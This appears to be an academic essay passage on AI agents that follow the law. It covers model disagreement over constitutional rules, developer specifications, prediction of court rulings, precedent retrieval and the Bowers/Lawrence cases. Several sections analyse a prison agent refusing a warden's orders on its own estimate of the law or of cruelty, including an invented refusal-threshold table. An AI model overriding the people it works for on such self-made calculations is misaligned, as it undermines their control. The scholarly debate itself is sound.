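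For their main experiment, the researchers rewrote 56 principles from an early constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, turning each into a rule such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five openly available models then judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about equality and fair treatment and another about acting solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations.

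The study by He and colleagues used 5,000 conversations to test the five rules that had produced the most disagreement. Each model judged every conversation thirteen times, once with no guidance and once under each of twelve interpretive instructions. Two of these resembled textualism and purposivism, and the other ten adapted narrower maxims that judges use to read statutes. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the models agree and rises as their answers split more evenly. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no guidance. Many of the instructions reduced it for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The researchers also report that rewriting the rules made judgments more consistent.

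Consistency matters because an agent that gave a different answer about the same prisoner each day would be useless. But five models can agree on a mistaken view of cruelty and still get a perfect score on the measure. The instructions also give no reason to choose one over another, and lawyers disagree about textualism and purposivism for the same reasons they disagree about moral clauses. The models in the study are now well behind the most capable ones, so the size of the disagreement may have changed.

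Tests of whether models obey the law have mostly covered narrow fields, such as the European Union's rules on data protection and AI. A test on unsettled moral clauses would be harder to build because it needs an answer key. Examiners could use later court decisions, which would test whether a model can predict them, or their own views of what is cruel, which would test whether a model shares those views.

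### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers already instruct their models about law and morality. According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the 2026 revision does not incorporate legal texts in this way. It relies mainly on the model's judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to be ethical, using words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense and not according to its own definition. In Dworkin's terms, Anthropic appeals to the concept without laying down a conception. The constitution includes the rule of law as one value among others, and Anthropic wants Claude's conscience to serve as a safeguard if the law permits something terrible. An agent that followed the document could decline to schedule the ninety days because they were cruel,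 without first deciding whether they were unlawful.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives legality a more definite role. It requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks instructions in a "chain of command" from the company down to the user. The 2025 version also tells models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by reporting users to the authorities. A model can still refuse an unlawful task, but the instruction to comply with the law does not settle what to do when nobody knows whether a task is unlawful. The Spec also contains moral words. Kolt and colleagues point out that it explains its principle "uphold fairness" with only a few short examples, whereas a court applying such a word could consult decades of decisions.

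## Court decisions and predicted rulings as a substitute for moral judgment

An AI agent that assigns prison cells may not need its own view of whether ninety days of solitary confinement is cruel. It could look up what courts have held about such confinement, or predict what a court would hold. Both tasks concern what judges do, so the agent could do them by descriptive moral reasoning.

### Holmes's bad man and Hart's judge

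Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on Massachusetts's highest court, proposed in an 1897 lecture that lawyers think of law as a matter of prediction. He told them to imagine a bad man who cares nothing for morality but wants to stay out of prison, and so only wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". Stiglitz (2026) points out in *The Predictable Court* that, on this view, law loses its meaning wherever nobody can predict the courts.

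Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* that the prediction theory of law might suit the bad man but could not suit a judge. A judge deciding whether flogging is cruel cannot settle the question by predicting the court's ruling, because the ruling is hers to make. She needs a reason to rule one way, and she treats the legal rule as that reason. Hart added that people can predict rulings only because judges regard rules as standards to follow, not as forecasts of their own behaviour.

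Hart also distinguished final decisions from infallible ones. In most games the scorer's ruling stands even if it is mistaken, but the scorer still ought to apply the scoring rule. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, people would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

O'Keefe and colleagues think that someone who is unsure of the law may be justified in acting on a prediction of how courts will rule. They do not adopt Holmes's theory of what law is, and they mention that it has met substantial criticism. Hart's objection does not apply to this use of prediction, since an agent that assigns cells is not a judge.

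### The predictive approach and its limits

Predicting court rulings is attractive because it ties an agent's conclusions to people who already have the authority to interpret the law. Most American lawyers think officials should take judicial interpretations seriously even when no judgment binds them.

Courts never rule on many of the laws that bind the executive branch. American judges usually decline to decide whether a president needed Congress's approval for a military strike, for example, so an agent would have few rulings to learn from. It could predict how a court would rule if it heard the case, but it would then be doing most of the legal reasoning itself. The president's own interpretations also bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government agents to refuse to follow them.

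An agent might also be able to influence the ruling it predicts. Bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon would make punishment less likely without making the act any more lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore forbid an agent to count such methods when predicting a ruling.

They compare this restriction with a practice in American federal courts. When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court, the judge usually has to apply state law. If the state courts' decisions are inconclusive, she makes an "Erie guess", named after *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), about how the state's highest court would rule. She may not base her guess on the fact that one of the state's judges takes bribes.

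Evidence about judges' ideology is harder to handle than evidence of bribery. Suppose that five of the nine Supreme Court justices have little sympathy for prisoners. This is good evidence of how they will vote on solitary confinement, but no reason to think it is lawful. If designers let an agent use such evidence, its view of the law may change whenever a justice retires. If they forbid it, the agent has to predict how judges would rule if they reasoned properly about cruelty. To do that, it needs a view about which reasoning is proper, so it still has to answer the moral question that prediction was supposed to replace.

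Relying on predicted rulings could also give individual judges a great deal of power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changes the interpretation that every law-following agent uses. Interested parties would pressure such judges, and one judge's eccentric philosophy could affect the whole country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, decide disputes about the law governing agents. Congress already requires three-judge panels for some election cases.

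### Retrieving similar cases

Designers could give the agent a library of past decisions. When the warden orders ninety days of solitary confinement, the agent finds the decisions with the most similar facts and follows their pattern. Kolt and colleagues report that some alignment researchers are already building such repositories to guide AI systems. A human reviewer can check the cases the agent found. Because the decisions are social sources, an exclusive positivist can also say that the agent is working with existing law.

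Deciding which cases are similar is difficult. An agent may find one ruling about a mentally ill prisoner held for seven months and another about a healthy prisoner held for ninety days. To choose between them, it has to judge whether illness matters more than duration. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that judges and language models both draw on past decisions, but there may be several plausible ways to treat a new case, and people may not want the answer that fits precedent best.

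An agent may also copy the results of past cases without examining their reasons. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this by giving language models written policies, a borderline fictional request, such as one for a refund or warranty repair, and similar past cases with their recorded outcomes. All three models moved towards the recorded outcomes. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, moved by tens of percentage points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but much less when they resembled a different request under the same policy. In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of the past cases pushed the decision the other way. The researchers warn that such a system can repeat wrong past decisions. Refund policies are much simpler than constitutional law, but a wrongly decided precedent could mislead an agent in the same way.

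### Estimating the probability that a court would condemn the act

An agent could estimate the probability that a court would condemn an act, rather than look for a matching case, and refuse if that probability is too high. The threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability of condemnation, *H* the harm of carrying out an order that a court would condemn, and *R* the harm of refusing an order that a court would uphold. The expected harm of obeying is *p* × *H*, and the expected harm of refusing is (1 − *p*) × *R*. Refusing is better if *p* is greater than *R* ÷ (*R* + *H*).

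The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. The cost of a wrong refusal, *R*, is 1 in every row.

| Order | Harm (*H*) | Threshold | Estimated *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month without access to the prison shop | 1 | 50% | 35% | Obey |
| Ten days of solitary confinement | 4 | 20% | 15% | Obey |
| Ninety days of solitary confinement for a mentally ill prisoner | 19 | 5% | 12% | Refuse and refer to a lawyer |

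The agent refuses the order that a court is least likely to condemn, because a mistake about it would do the most damage.

No court publishes values for *H* and *R*, so the designers have to choose them. If they decide that leaving a violent prisoner among the guards is five times as bad as the table assumes, the threshold for the ninety days rises to 5 ÷ 24, or about 21 per cent. The agent then obeys, although its estimate of *p* has not changed.

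The calculation also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that courts would condemn about 12 out of every 100 orders to which the agent gives a 12 per cent chance of being condemned. Checking this requires rulings on many such orders, but few prison orders reach a judge.

### How well models predict rulings

Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, trained a language model on about a thousand Supreme Court decisions since 2010. For each case he gave it material such as the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript. He then tested it on the term that began in October 2024, which he had kept out of the training data.

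The model correctly predicted 74 per cent of the justices' votes and 82 per cent of case outcomes. A website that combines human forecasts got 80 per cent of votes and 76 per cent of outcomes right in the same term. The court decides only fifty to sixty argued cases a year, so the model's lead on outcomes is about three cases. Always predicting a win for the party that appealed would also do fairly well, since Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, reports that this party has historically won at least 66 per cent of the time.

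Stiglitz found that the model's probabilities were well calibrated. Cases about judicial power were easy to predict, and cases about criminal procedure were hard. The standard database of Supreme Court cases files disputes about cruel punishment under criminal procedure, so prediction may be least reliable in the cases where a prison's agent most needs it. Stiglitz thinks unpredictability may be a sign of judicial discretion, though he allows for other explanations, such as different incentives to go to court. The hearing improved the model's predictions considerably, but the agent would have to act without a hearing, briefs or a lower-court ruling to consult.

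A prediction can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with the law. Stiglitz describes an earlier contest in which a simple model correctly predicted 75 per cent of outcomes from six features of each case, including the appeals court it came from and the type of party that had appealed. Legal experts predicted 59 per cent. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. Much of the models' accuracy about individual justices came from the court's usual ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds.

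### What published opinions leave out

Most research on predicting judgments uses texts that judges wrote after they had decided. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the results, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. The models used a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts to predict whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result.

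The researchers scored the predictions by macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to each type of result and is 1 for a perfect predictor. The best model scored 0.623, and two legal experts who saw the same material scored about 0.51. But the summaries often contained clues to the outcome, such as the phrase "claimant failed to". A model limited to 200 three-word phrases identified as clues, 4 per cent of those available, still scored 0.561. The best model scored 0.616 when retrained without these phrases, so it did not need the most obvious clues, although a judge's choice of facts may reveal the outcome in subtler ways.

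Opinions also omit parts of the reasoning behind them, often deliberately, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in their report of the Cambridge workshop. For example, a judge may not mention a compromise with a colleague. A model trained on opinions learns how judges justify rulings on cruelty, which may differ from how they reach them. It also learns nothing from disputes that the parties settled.

### Bowers v. Hardwick and Lawrence v. Texas

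In 1982 a police officer arrested Michael Hardwick in his bedroom in Atlanta for having sex with another man. Georgia law allowed up to twenty years in prison for this. The prosecutor did not pursue the charge, but Hardwick challenged the law under the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects liberty. A federal appeals court sided with him, but in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell first voted for Hardwick in private, then changed sides, and said in 1990 that he had probably made a mistake.

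In 1998, Houston police arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner under a Texas ban on sex between people of the same sex, and a court fined them $200 each. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), and five justices overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986). Justice Kennedy wrote for them, "*Bowers* was not correct when it was decided, and it is not correct today."

Suppose police in Georgia had used a law-following agent in 1990 to check whether arrests were lawful. An agent that retrieved similar cases would have found *Bowers*, and an agent that predicted rulings would have expected other courts to follow it. Both would have approved an arrest like Hardwick's.

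An exclusive positivist will say that the agent was right about the law. *Bowers* had settled the federal question, the arrest was lawful under the federal constitution, and the law changed in 2003. She has to read Kennedy's sentence as a criticism of how the judges used their directed power in 1986. She can add that the agent helped do something unjust, and that the agent's designers should have given it some standard besides the law.

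An inclusive positivist who thinks that the Fourteenth Amendment refers to the liberty that people are in fact entitled to can take Kennedy literally. On her view, the arrest was unlawful in 1990, and the agent had accurately predicted a series of legal mistakes. Rulings are then evidence of the law, but sometimes misleading. If officials also accept that a Supreme Court decision replaces the moral test until the Court overrules that decision, however, she will agree with the exclusive positivist that the arrest was lawful.

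Exclusive positivists have their own reason not to equate law with prediction, since a decision can still be law when its overruling is predictable. By early 2003, only 13 states still had sodomy laws, down from 25 in 1986, and a good forecaster might have expected the Supreme Court to overrule *Bowers*. An agent that acted on this forecast would have refused to approve an arrest that existing law still permitted. The Court tells lower courts to follow its precedents until it overrules them itself, but Missouri's Supreme Court did not wait when it set aside Christopher Simmons's death sentence two years before *Roper*. Designers would have to decide whether an agent should follow binding precedents or act on predictions that they will be overruled.

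The agent's own moral judgment might have been no better in 1990. Polls in the mid-1980s found that most Americans thought gay sex should be illegal, and an agent trained on their opinions could have approved the arrest without consulting any court. Still, *Bowers* shows that an agent that relies on courts will repeat their moral mistakes in its own decisions.

### When courts consult the same models

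Judges themselves have begun to consider using language models. Kieffaber (2025) discusses a 2024 opinion in which Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked why judges should not use ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, is working on an AI system that would decide disputes.

AI systems may follow precedent more closely than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges had responded to sympathy. The model is now old, and the experiment used a single case. But if judges in 2003 had relied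 on such a system, they would have been less likely to overrule *Bowers*.

Models may differ from one another less than judges do. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the hypothetical votes of 40 models in 1,749 Supreme Court cases with the votes of 16 justices, and found that the models clustered more closely than the justices. If courts used similar models, an error the models shared would be less likely to lead to a dissent, or to a conflict between courts that a higher court might resolve.

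The error would also be harder to notice, because an agent that predicts a court will look very accurate if the court consults the same model, even if both are wrong about what is cruel. Hart's objection then applies, because a judge who adopts the model's forecast as her ruling has no independent reason for it. The forecasts were useful only while judges were trying to apply the law.

Stiglitz worries that reliance on prediction would give courts fewer chances to change the law, because people settle or abandon cases they expect to lose. Lawrence and Garner, for example, appealed small fines even though the leading precedent was against them. Stiglitz suggests that courts could control how predictable they are, for instance by publishing unsigned opinions or waiting longer to announce which judges will hear a case. Such measures would also make law-following agents worse at predicting the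 courts' rulings.

Exclusive positivists can easily account for a ruling copied from a model's forecast, which on their view is law because a court issued it. The practice matters more for inclusive positivists, who hold that a moral test of validity exists only while officials accept it. If judges came to treat a model's forecast as settling whether a punishment is cruel, and nobody criticised them for it, the forecast would become the legal test, even if the constitution still used the word "cruel".
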